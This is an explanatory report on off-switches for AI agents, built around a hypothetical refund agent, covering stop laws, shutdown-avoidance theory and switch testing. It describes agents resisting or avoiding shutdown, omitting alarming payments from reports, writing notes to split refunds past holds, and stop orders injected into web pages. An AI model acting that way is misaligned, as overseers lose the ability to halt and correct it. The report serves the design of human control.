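Written permission isn't enough if employees expect punishment for using it. After a mistaken stop, it is obvious who ordered it and what it cost ($4,800 for 20 minutes), whereas when nobody stops a real fault, the fault gets the blame. An employee who thinks about her own position will therefore wait too long. Legal scholars use a related term, "liability sponge", for the person beside an automated system who absorbs the blame without having real control.

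The retailer can promise that nobody will be penalized for a stop ordered in good faith and within these limits, even if it proves unnecessary. It should charge the cost to the agent's budget, not the employee's department. The promise wouldn't cover sabotage, or someone who repeatedly ignores a check that has cleared the agent. Since the calculation predicts about two mistaken stops a week, a month without any would suggest the detector has failed or people are afraid to use the switch.

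### What the law requires

Of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed, only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those concern a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese law. In Korea, the head of a central government agency can require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, gives companies and authorities a role in suspending a system after a serious incident.

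The AI Act's requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider, roughly the vendor, to build the system so that the people overseeing it can halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar means. Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend use if it has "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act doesn't specify which employee may order the halt or how much evidence counts as a reason, and it doesn't allow any public authority to use the stop button. Regulators can restrict, withdraw or recall a system, but the procedure can give the company up to fifteen working days to act.

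Companies don't have to comply with either article yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so the retailer may never have to comply with either article.

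The United States has no federal AI law that lets anyone halt a running system, which is why the government used export controls against Fable 5. The bill that comes closest is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offering them to others earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to:

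- stop the model from producing output
- cut off users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include sabotage of a shutdown order, unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, a system hiding its actions from monitoring, and loss of control. The measure would have to be proportionate to the incident. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could later go to court, but the request for reconsideration wouldn't suspend the order. Defying the order could cost $20 million a day.

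Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their leadership, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended in January.

The FRONTIER Act, also introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The standards under the Stop Rogue AI Act, which its sponsors announced on 9 September, would also cover how to track agents and verify who built them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a plan to ban "superintelligence", which would prevent such systems rather than stop them. Senator John Kennedy also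 planned a kill-switch bill, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the Senate proposals.

Two years earlier, California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully and to take into account that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. The state's current law on frontier models requires developers to report critical safety incidents but does not give anyone the power to interrupt a model.

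The following table compares these provisions with three of the retailer's requirements.

| Provision | Speed | Narrow scope | Switch in the deployer's hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | No time limit | Not required | Yes, for the people who oversee the system |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | No time limit for the suspension | No, the deployer suspends use of the system | The duty is the deployer's, but the article specifies no switch |
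| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The company confirms compliance "as soon as practicable" | Yes, by account, user or pattern of use | No, the company offering the system holds it |
| S.B. 1047 (vetoed) | "Promptly" | No, full shutdown | No, the developer holds it |

None of them sets a time limit in seconds or minutes, so a retailer that met every requirement in the table could still take an hour to stop its refunds. Perez finds that legal institutions are generally weak at interrupting small harms before they add up, and overpayments of $50 each are such harms.

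### Objections to government-ordered stops

Some critics think a mandatory switch could do more damage than the AI it is meant to stop. A 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner is titled *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*. If hospitals, airlines and banks all rely on one model, an order to shut it down halts their work at the same moment. Anyone who could forge such an order, or take over the mechanism that carries it out, would have a powerful weapon.

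The proposed Act partly addresses this. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, each company would carry out the order itself, so Homeland Security would get no universal switch and no direct access to companies' servers. An attacker would then have to deceive or break into each company separately. When writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a system down or moving its users to a backup, but wouldn't have to adopt them. Whether hospitals would have a backup depends on those rules, which don't exist yet.

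The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein is more concerned about the lack of standards for using this power. According to Small Wars Journal's summary of his argument, *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the June order on Fable 5 showed that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when to use it. He objects to that order more than to government stops in general. Anthropic, which contested the order, accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The AI Kill Switch Act would supply some of what was missing, including a list of triggers, a report to Congress and a route to the courts.

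The bill's triggers are broad, however. It defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, and it sets no minimum harm, so fairly minor misbehaviour could qualify. The Secretary who issues an order also hears the first appeal, which fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. Frazier and Klaassen (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, likewise argue that calls for kill switches leave dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when.

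A government order may also come too late. Under the bill, the Secretary must consult two other officials and determine that an incident has already occurred, and companies have 15 days to report one. This process is too slow to stop a fault that does its damage in minutes, but it could work against a danger that continues for days, especially if the company refuses to act.

The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, which preceded its introduction by days. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, whereas the intrusion began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* suggests that Europe's reporting rules may also not cover the internal model that carried out most of the intrusion.

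One argument for letting companies decide is that they know their systems and can act fastest. The Hugging Face case supports the claim about speed, because no official could have stopped agents that OpenAI itself hadn't noticed. But companies may also keep evidence to themselves. Nolan (2026) reports that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Perez therefore wants authorities and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to the evidence, along with emergency powers to order a stop at the level of infrastructure such as cloud services.

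With access to evidence, a government could apply the same threshold as the retailer. Suspending one account for a day disrupts little, so a credible warning may be enough. Withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people is far more disruptive, so it needs either much stronger evidence or a much larger danger. The bill's proportionality requirement is consistent with this approach, but it would apply only after an incident, and the least disruptive and most reversible stops are most useful before one.

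## Whether the agent itself accepts being stopped

Laws and company rules can settle who may order a stop, but the agent itself may affect whether the stop works. The refund agent could leave a warning out of its report to the clerk, or finish its payments through a tool that nobody thought to block. It could do this without any fear of death, simply because it has a goal that it can't reach once it is off.

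### Why an agent might avoid a stop

Suppose the retailer trains its agent to pay as many valid refunds a day as it can. At 120 a minute, that is 172,800. If staff stop the agent at noon it pays half as many, so a plan that prevents the stop scores higher than one that allows it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, put the point in a phrase of Stuart Russell's, one of the paper's authors: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Nobody has to program self-preservation into the agent, because staying on helps with almost any goal that takes time. (In this literature, an agent "prefers" whatever it reliably chooses. The word implies nothing about feelings.)

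Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this reasoning considers only one goal at a time. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and staying on can serve one while damaging another. Without knowing all of an agent's goals and how it weighs them, nobody can conclude that it will probably avoid a stop. He is right, but he is arguing against the claim that AI threatens humanity's survival, which needs much stronger premises than a deployer needs to justify preparing. The retailer has reason to prepare even if avoidance is merely possible.

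Krakovna and Kramar offered a mathematical version of the worry in 2023, which Thorstad also examines. An agent sees only some situations in training, so many reward functions (rules that score each situation) fit what it has seen. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of these. Some of these functions make shutting down the best choice in a new situation. Swapping such a function's score for being off with its score for a state that the agent can keep returning to means that shutting down is no longer best, if the agent gives later rewards enough weight. The more such states there are, the smaller the share of reward functions that favour shutdown.

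Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. He writes that a model which has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even though it has never seen one. The same may hold for shutdown requests, especially if training included some.

In tests that Thorstad reviews, some frontier models interfered with their own shutdown. They did so less often when the shutdown request and the reason for it were clear.

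### Corrigibility and utility indifference

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the default incentives to resist. As Thorstad summarises their requirements, such a system:

- tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them
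- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

Interruptibility is narrower than corrigibility. An interruptible agent halts on command and never tries to cause or prevent a stop, but it may still leave a broken switch unrepaired, which a corrigible agent would not do.

Utility indifference was an early idea for getting an agent not to interfere with its off-switch. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A capable AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, but it would have no reason to if it were indifferent to the explosion. Arbital's encyclopedia entry of the same name lists three desired properties: the agent wants to keep the switch and its effect, doesn't want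 to prevent anyone from pressing it, and doesn't want to cause anyone to press it.

The method uses two utility functions, which are rules that give each outcome a number for the agent to maximise. *U*<sub>X</sub> covers normal work and *U*<sub>Y</sub> covers shutting down. When somebody presses the switch, the agent changes from the first to the second and receives a compensating amount:

compensation = (highest expected *U*<sub>X</sub>) − (highest expected *U*<sub>Y</sub>)

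Suppose the refund agent expects 100 points from working and 1 point from shutting down cleanly. Without compensation, it loses 99 points when someone presses the switch. With 99 points of compensation, it gets 100 either way, so it gains nothing by blocking the switch or by pressing it.

Indifference is a weak kind of acceptance, because any small advantage can then decide what the agent does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that, at best, Soares's approach makes a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. If checking for stop orders slows each refund slightly, such an agent scores a little more by removing the check, and it loses nothing by having no switch.

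The minus sign in the formula also removes the agent's reason to prepare for a stop. Suppose the agent could save careful records that would raise the value of a clean shutdown from 1 point to 5. The compensation would fall from 99 to 95 and the total would stay at 100, so the agent wouldn't keep the records if doing so took any effort. The LessWrong entry *Utility indifference* reports that researchers now believe this version is flawed, and warns against ever putting a negative sign in front of a utility function.

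### Learning while people interrupt

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, examines agents that learn by reinforcement, which means trying actions, receiving rewards and adjusting. MIRI, a research institute that works on this problem, explains in its announcement *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) that an agent that expects rewards from a sequence of actions may learn in the long run to avoid interruptions, for example by disabling the red button used to stop it.

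"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) treats an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions. The definition has three parts: a signal that starts an interruption, a probability that the interruption takes effect at each step, and a substitute policy the agent follows meanwhile, such as doing nothing. An agent is safely interruptible if that probability can rise towards 1 and the agent still learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions.

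Two standard learning methods differ on this test. A hypothetical refund agent chooses between two routes for each task. The supervised route earns nothing by itself but leads to a checkpoint, where the agent earns 10 points for paying the refund or 0 for halting. The other route avoids the checkpoint and earns 6 points. In half of the supervised runs, staff make the agent halt at the checkpoint.

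Both methods keep a running estimate, *Q*, of what each action is worth in each state. After taking an action, the agent moves its estimate towards a target, made up of the immediate reward *r* and the value of what comes next:

- Q-learning: *r* + the highest *Q* among the actions available next
- Sarsa: *r* + the *Q* of the action actually taken next

The forced halt doesn't change Q-learning's estimate, because Q-learning uses the value of the best action available, which was still paying. Sarsa averages the halts into its estimate. (Both methods normally discount later rewards, which this example leaves out.)

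| Method | Learned value of the supervised route | Value of the other route | Route the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 6 | Supervised |
| Sarsa | About 5 | 6 | The one without a checkpoint |
| Modified Sarsa | 10 | 6 | Supervised |

Sarsa's estimates drift gradually. Suppose its estimate for the supervised route starts at 10 and moves a tenth of the way to the target after each run, and staff interrupt every other run, beginning with the first. The estimate goes to 9, then 9.1, then 8.19. After the thirteenth run it is 5.94, below the other route's 6 points, and the agent starts to avoid the checkpoint even though nobody rewarded it for escaping supervision.

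Orseau and Armstrong make a small change to Sarsa so that its learning target uses the action the agent's own policy would have chosen next, instead of the halt that staff imposed. MIRI adds that they extend the result to ideal agents in deterministic computable environments, though such agents are too demanding for any real computer to run.

Even Q-learning needs some uninterrupted runs. If staff halted the agent at every visit to the checkpoint, it would never pay there and never discover the 10 points. To be sure of learning the right values, the agent must keep trying every action in every state indefinitely. The chance of an interruption may therefore approach certainty, but not too quickly.

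Suppose that on the *n*th visit, staff leave the agent alone with probability 1/√*n*, and that an agent left alone experiments with an action other than the one it currently rates best, also with probability 1/√*n*. By the hundredth visit, staff interrupt the agent nine times in ten. The chance of an experiment on visit *n* is 1/*n*, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent keeps experimenting indefinitely. If staff instead left the agent alone with probability 1/*n*, the expected total number of experiments would be about 2.6, which is too few to learn from.

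The guarantee depends on recording the interruption as something done to the agent. If the log records "paid, 0 points" for the runs that staff halted, Q-learning will also value paying at 5 points and take the other route. Safe interruptibility also doesn't settle what an agent would do if it understood the switch and could plan around it, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat as a separate, complementary question.

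### The Off-Switch Game

The robot in the Off-Switch Game aims only to do what is best for a particular human, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once without consulting her. It can propose the action and let her either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off.

Take an action that is worth +10 to her with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05:

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
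|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 8.5 |
| Defer to a perfect overseer | +10 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deferring is better by 1 point, the expected harm that the overseer prevents (0.05 × 20). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot never loses by deferring to a rational human, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could either help or harm her. Her choice is informative because she switches the robot off only when the action would harm her. A robot that believed she used the switch at random would not have this reason to leave it alone.

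Real overseers make mistakes. Let *e* be the chance that she makes the wrong choice, in either direction. The value of deferring becomes:

9.5 × (1 − *e*) − 1 × *e* = 9.5 − 10.5*e*

This equals 8.5 when *e* is 1 ÷ 10.5, or about 9.5%. If *e* is higher, a robot that cares only about her interests does better by bypassing her. Most of the loss comes from good actions that she blocks by mistake, because good actions are much more common than bad ones. An overseer who presses the switch at every false alarm therefore gives the robot less reason to respect the switch.

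Confidence has the same effect. If the chance of a bad outcome is 0.1% instead of 5%, deferring pays only while the overseer errs in fewer than about 0.2% of cases. The paper's own example is a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, the toddler's judgement is poor, and showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible. (The paper's model of human error is kinder than a fixed *e*, since its overseer errs mainly when little is at stake.)

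Designers could try to make the robot less confident, but a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants chooses worse actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows faster when the robot has more actions to choose from.

They also acknowledge that, in the model, the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what she wants from that source, and then decide for itself whether to act.

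In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg and colleagues (2017) make the model more formal, with Nature drawing the action's value from a known distribution. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) find that version artificial because its irrational human picks whatever is worst for her and its robot never learns from her choices. In their own version, the robot first learns from a set of the human's past preferences.

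In 1,000 simulated cases where the human's stated preferences contained errors, a robot that worked with a single best estimate of what she wanted never deferred to her. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, even when they calculated it only approximately. If sending messages to the robot burdens the human, a robot without uncertainty avoids supervision even when she is perfectly rational.

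When companies train language models, the people who compare answers usually have to pick a winner, even when neither answer is better overall. A sensible person may then pick one answer today and the other tomorrow, which makes her look unreliable to a system that learns from her choices. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, this gives a robot without uncertainty a reason to avoid her supervision. They propose letting people reply that two answers can't be ranked.

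They also discuss a criticism that they don't claim to have answered. If the human and the robot hold different beliefs about the world, the guarantees can fail even when both want the same things. The refund agent could want to pay customers correctly, just as the retailer does, and still resist a stop because it trusts an incorrect table of exchange rates.

The game also assumes a robot whose only goal is the human's benefit. Building such a robot is a large part of the problem, so we can infer little from the result about an agent that is merely rewarded for refunds.

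### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

Elliott Thornley (2024) poses the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise does its work competently. His theorems suggest that this combination is hard to achieve in an agent with ordinary preferences.

In Thorstad's account of the main theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. Suppose the button has a 10% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone, 1% if the agent tries to prevent a press and 99% if the agent tries to press it. The agent values staying on at 100 and being off at 1. Leaving the button alone is then worth 90.1, trying to prevent a press is worth 99.01 and trying to press it is worth 1.99, so the agent tries to prevent a press. If it valued being off more than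 staying on, it would try to press the button. Only an agent with no preference between staying on and being off leaves the button alone, and according to a further theorem, an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference.

Most of the six assumptions are familiar from decision theory, for instance that the agent ranks its options consistently. The most disputed is that the agent cares only about results and not about whether it tampered with the button.

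Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog prefers to eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent can prefer to stay on, yet prefer to shut down once somebody has asked. The request is also evidence that the agent's work may be doing harm, as in the Off-Switch Game. His objection considerably weakens the theorem for agents that give weight to human wishes, but the theorem still applies to agents that don't or that misunderstand the request.

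Thornley proposes dropping the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. The agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. It has no preference between a short run and a long one, which differs from being indifferent. An indifferent agent takes the long run if somebody adds a cent to it, whereas an agent with no preference still chooses at random. This avoids the weakness of utility indifference, where a tiny advantage was enough to make the agent remove the switch.

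Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents this way in 2026. The agents moved around small grids, collected coins and could make the game last longer by pressing a button. The researchers scored them on two measures:

- Neutrality is −∑ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*, where *p* is the chance that the agent brings about each possible length. With two lengths it is highest, at 1, when each has a 50% chance.
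- Usefulness compares the coins collected with the most that anyone could collect in a run of that length, averaged over the lengths.

The agents came close to the best possible score on both.

The main objection, which Thorstad presses, is that an agent neutral about how long it runs does less good work than it could. Suppose a short run allows 100 correct refunds and a long one 1,000. An ordinary agent always extends the run and issues 1,000 refunds. A perfectly neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 550, yet it gets a perfect Usefulness score because it does as well as possible at each length. The gap grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

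How much this matters depends on who decides how long the agent runs. An agent sent to finish a long research project is much less useful if it is as likely to stop early as to continue. The refund agent has little legitimate need to keep itself running, because the retailer's staff and ordinary software decide how long it runs.

### Putting the stop command above everything else

Benavoli and colleagues suggest ranking obeying the stop command above any amount of other work. Their running example is also an agent that handles refunds, for an online shop, but they apply the ranking to agents in general.

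Giving an agent a bonus for obeying a stop command does not reliably make it accept being stopped. Suppose each refund it pays is worth 10 points and obeying is worth 1,000. Disobeying scores higher once it would let the agent pay more than 100 further refunds, which takes about 50 seconds at 120 refunds a minute. A larger bonus only postpones the problem. An infinite bonus makes the agent useless, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 20 and the agent can no longer tell good work from bad.

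They therefore use two numbers, which the agent compares in order, as a dictionary compares the first letters of two words before the second:

(1 if the agent follows the current instruction and 0 if it doesn't, value of the work)

The agent scores each plan first on obedience to stop orders, then on how well it does the task, such as issuing refunds. It compares task scores only if the obedience scores are equal, so no quantity of refunds can outweigh an order to stop. Among obedient plans, the agent still picks the one that does the task best. Shutting itself down when nobody has ordered a stop also counts as disobedience.

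It is hard to get a trained system to follow such a rule. An agent that learns from people's choices needs to know, for each choice, whether a stop was in force. Without that information, it learns to stay on or shut down depending on which was more common in the data. Benavoli and colleagues think it is more sensible to build in the top layer by hand and let the agent learn only the value of the work, but they leave the implementation to future research.

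A strict ranking also works badly under uncertainty. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a stop order exists but hasn't reached the agent. If checking again reduces that chance at all, the agent must put checking ahead of every refund, and it might check forever. Benavoli and colleagues find the same problem in rules like "do not kill", which, read literally, could forbid driving. They argue that a stop command is much clearer. That is true when the command arrives on a dedicated line, but less true when the agent reads thousands of customers' messages, some of which contain the word "stop".

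### An agent that aims to be shut down

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down. The AI does useful work as a secondary goal, and only because it can't reach the off switch. If it is more capable than its makers expected, it reaches the switch and shuts itself down. Conitzer compares this to a safety valve that opens at a certain pressure.

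He places the AI inside two nested sandboxes. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability can get out and reach a simple button just outside that shuts it down. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. To guard against unrestricted internet access, for example, the makers could set up a public web page that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it, and tell the AI the address. An AI that gained free access to the web would then visit that page.

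Conitzer's argument that this would work requires four things for every dangerous level of ability:

1. A lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. The makers test an AI between the two levels before they build a stronger one.
3. That AI really does escape and press the button at once.
4. The makers then stop building stronger AIs.

He calls these assumptions strong and says they show how hard it would be to build a foolproof arrangement. The second fails if the AI's abilities increase suddenly, and the fourth fails if the makers respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again. Society might also come to depend on an AI that works well for years before it finds the button.

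*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) attributes the main objection to Soares and colleagues, who argue that an agent that seeks shutdown has an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down. The refund agent could overpay customers until somebody pressed the switch. Goldstein and Robinson think the problem is not so serious, and they value shutdown-seeking as a tripwire because an agent that escaped control would shut down instead of harming people. The objection seems stronger in an ordinary business, where staff stop an agent mainly because it does harm, so doing harm is the most reliable way to get stopped. Conitzer mentions an alternative that reverses this incentive, in which the makers promise to shut the AI down once it has done its job reasonably well.

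*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that an agent that seeks shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful, because it will switch itself off before doing any work. This would be a problem if the agent had easy access to the button.

### When the agent's attitude still matters

None of these proposals is ready for the retailer to buy, and it doesn't need one for most stops. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, model a shutdown as a sequence in which the agent makes a first decision, a human gives or withholds a command, the agent decides whether to obey, and the system does or doesn't shut down. Because the model separates obedience from shutdown, it can describe a command that takes effect whatever the agent decides. Closing the gateway and cancelling the payment key is a command of this kind, provided that the agent can't change either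 of them, because no refunds are paid even if the agent keeps requesting them.

An agent can influence whether anyone tries to stop it, and an external switch doesn't prevent this. If the clerk relies on the agent's own summary of the day's refunds, what the agent includes can affect whether she uses the switch. Even without intending to avoid a stop, an agent trained to write reassuring reports may omit a payment that would have alarmed her. This is another reason to base the alarm on the payment company's records.

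Carey and Everitt's strictest standard, "shutdown instructability", covers this first decision. To meet it, an agent must always shut down when told to, make sure it is told to whenever continuing would do more harm than good, and never do harm by shutting down. Obedience alone doesn't satisfy the second condition, because the agent also has to bring problems to people's attention. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* uses a looser definition, which lets an agent resist for a while if it shuts down later. Without an external switch, a minute of resistance from the refund agent would cost $1,200.

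Whether the agent accepts being stopped also matters when an orderly halt needs its help. A gateway can block payments, but the agent may hold the only record of what it promised a customer or which sub-agents it started. The retailer can reduce this dependence by having the orchestrator record each promise and each new sub-agent immediately.

Whether an agent accepts being stopped matters most to outsiders, who can only block someone else's agent from their own systems. To halt it altogether, they may have to put a message where the agent will read it, which works only if the agent complies.

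### What interrupted runs can teach

An agent trained on records of its past work can learn to avoid being stopped, even if nobody intends it. Many companies improve their agents this way. If the retailer scores each run by the number of refunds paid, runs that staff stopped will score badly, and so will whatever the agent did just before the stop. That action may have been right. For example, the agent may have reported an odd exchange rate to the clerk, who then pressed the switch. Training on that score teaches the agent to report such problems less often.

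Language models are more likely to learn to resist being stopped than Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee for Q-learning suggests. Reinforcement learning for these models mostly uses on-policy methods, which, like Sarsa, learn from what the model actually did, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply.

Deleting every interrupted run is a poor remedy, because staff stop the agent most often when something has gone wrong. If the retailer keeps only the uninterrupted runs, the training data loses the worst mistakes and every example of the agent halting properly.

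There is a real tension here between two of the theories. A safely interruptible agent learns as though the interruption had never happened, while the robot in the Off-Switch Game treats the human's choice as evidence that its plan was bad. The retailer can use both ideas by separating the stop from the mistake:

- The log marks a forced halt as the staff's action and gives the agent no penalty for it.
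- Somebody checks the refunds themselves, and the wrong ones count against the agent whether or not anyone stopped it.
- The training data include stops that turned out to be unnecessary, with compliance scored as correct.

Some agents are never retrained on the retailer's data but keep notes between tasks. An agent could learn to avoid holds within a day from a note such as "large refunds get held at the gateway, split them into small ones". It may have written the note as a harmless tip for working faster. Staff should search the notes for mentions of holds, limits and stops, particularly after a real stop.

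### Stop orders from strangers

An agent that halts whenever anyone tells it to is also faulty. Perez points out that a stop button anyone can press invites use without cause, and that an escalator that halts suddenly can itself injure riders. Far more people can reach the refund agent than an escalator's stop button. The agent reads 172,800 messages a day, and if one in 100,000 contained a stop order that it obeyed, it would halt about 1.7 times a day. At 20 minutes each, those halts would cost the retailer about $8,300 a day. A competitor or prankster could cause many more by sending stop orders deliberately.

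The benchmark by Lee and colleagues tests this problem by running 250 legitimate tasks, as well as harmful ones, with the same stop signals on the web pages. All four kinds of signal disturbed the legitimate agents. One kind, a forceful command to halt, stopped legitimate work as readily as harmful work. Another tried to get the model to conclude that its task was wrong. Obeying such text leaves an agent open to sabotage, but outsiders have a harder time stopping an agent that ignores it, and no wording has yet solved both problems.

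The retailer can avoid this choice for its own agent by keeping stop orders out of the text that the agent reads. Staff send the order to the control service, and ordinary software checks it before closing the gateway. The order includes the scope of the stop, the time, a number that can be used only once, and a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The time and the number allow the software to reject a genuine order that an attacker has copied and sent again.

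The agent shouldn't be the one to check whether a stop order is genuine, because a stranger could fool it, as happened to the agent in Perez's account, and because it could reject a genuine order. Sub-agents need the same protection, so they should take stop orders from the control service and not from another agent's message.

Messages from strangers can still contain useful evidence. If a customer writes "stop, you've sent me too much", the agent should hold only that customer's refund and pass the message to staff. If each such message held all refunds for a minute, anyone could keep the whole system halted by writing once a minute.

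Identity checks shouldn't slow a genuine stop. If a clerk spends five minutes recovering a password while the fault continues, the retailer loses $6,000, which is more than the $4,800 an unnecessary 20-minute stop costs. A light check, such as a card that everyone on duty carries, is therefore enough for a stop. An order to resume needs a stricter check, because a forged order could restart the overpayments while the staff believe the agent is off.

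## Testing the off-switch before it is needed

The off-switch depends on many parts working in the same few minutes, including the clerk's card, the control service, every gateway, the payment company's page for cancelling keys and the spare credential. Its reliability on demand is the chance that it works when somebody uses it.

Ordinary use already tests some parts of the off-switch. In the earlier example, false alarms alone make the gateway hold refunds about 14 times a day, so staff would soon notice if the gateway stopped closing. But they may go years without cancelling the payment key or blocking the vendor's address.

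### How an unused switch breaks

Kelly's *AI Agent Kill Switches* describes how software changes can break a switch. If the way an agent gets its tokens changes, the command that revokes them may start returning an error that nobody reads. After an upgrade to the agent framework, a shutdown may no longer reach the sub-agents. A switch can also fail because the spare credential expires after a year, or because the only engineer with a login for the payment company's site leaves. None of this raises an alarm, because nobody is using that part of the switch.

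Kelly, who writes for a company that sells kill switches, cites a survey in which only 5% of security leaders felt confident of containing a compromised AI agent. Kelly suspects that most of the others have a switch they've never tested. That is a guess, since leaders whose companies have no switch would also lack confidence.

Kelly's advice to prefer a stop that normal operation exercises is sound, and a lease partly meets it. If renewals fail, refunds halt and customers complain. But normal operation doesn't test what happens when a lease lapses. A server that kept issuing refunds after its lease expired would appear to work normally until staff stopped the renewals.

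Testing two safeguards only together can also hide a fault in one of them. The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon rig, a device meant to seal the oil well in an emergency, failed in 2010. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found disconnected wires and a drained battery in one of its two control pods and a miswired solenoid, an electrically operated part, in the other. According to Control Global's *Massive Oil Spills*, the companies had tested the device only as a whole, and separate tests of its safety systems would probably have revealed the wiring faults and the drained battery. The retailer could make the same mistake if its drill closes the gateway and cancels the key together, because refunds would stop even if one of the two safeguards were broken.

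### Probability of failure on demand

Industrial engineers measure the opposite of reliability, the probability of failure on demand. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical/Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that this probability rises over time until a test reveals the hidden failure and somebody repairs it. The average between tests is roughly:

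silent failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

The rate times the interval gives the chance that the switch breaks between two tests. If it breaks at a random moment, it stays broken for half the interval on average, which is why the formula divides by two. Suppose the retailer's switch breaks silently once in two years, a rate of 0.5 a year:

| Time between tests | Average chance that the switch is broken |
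|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% |
| 3 months | 6% |
| 1 month | 2% |
| 1 week | 0.5% |

The formula is accurate only for small values. The exact version in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of university lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives about 21% for yearly tests and still about 2% for monthly ones.

The slides also count the time a switch is out of order after a test reveals the fault, if the equipment keeps running unprotected. At 0.5 failures a year and a month for each repair, this adds unprotected time equal to about 4% of the year, twice as much as silent failures add under monthly testing. The retailer can avoid most of it by capping or pausing the agent's refunds until the repair is finished.

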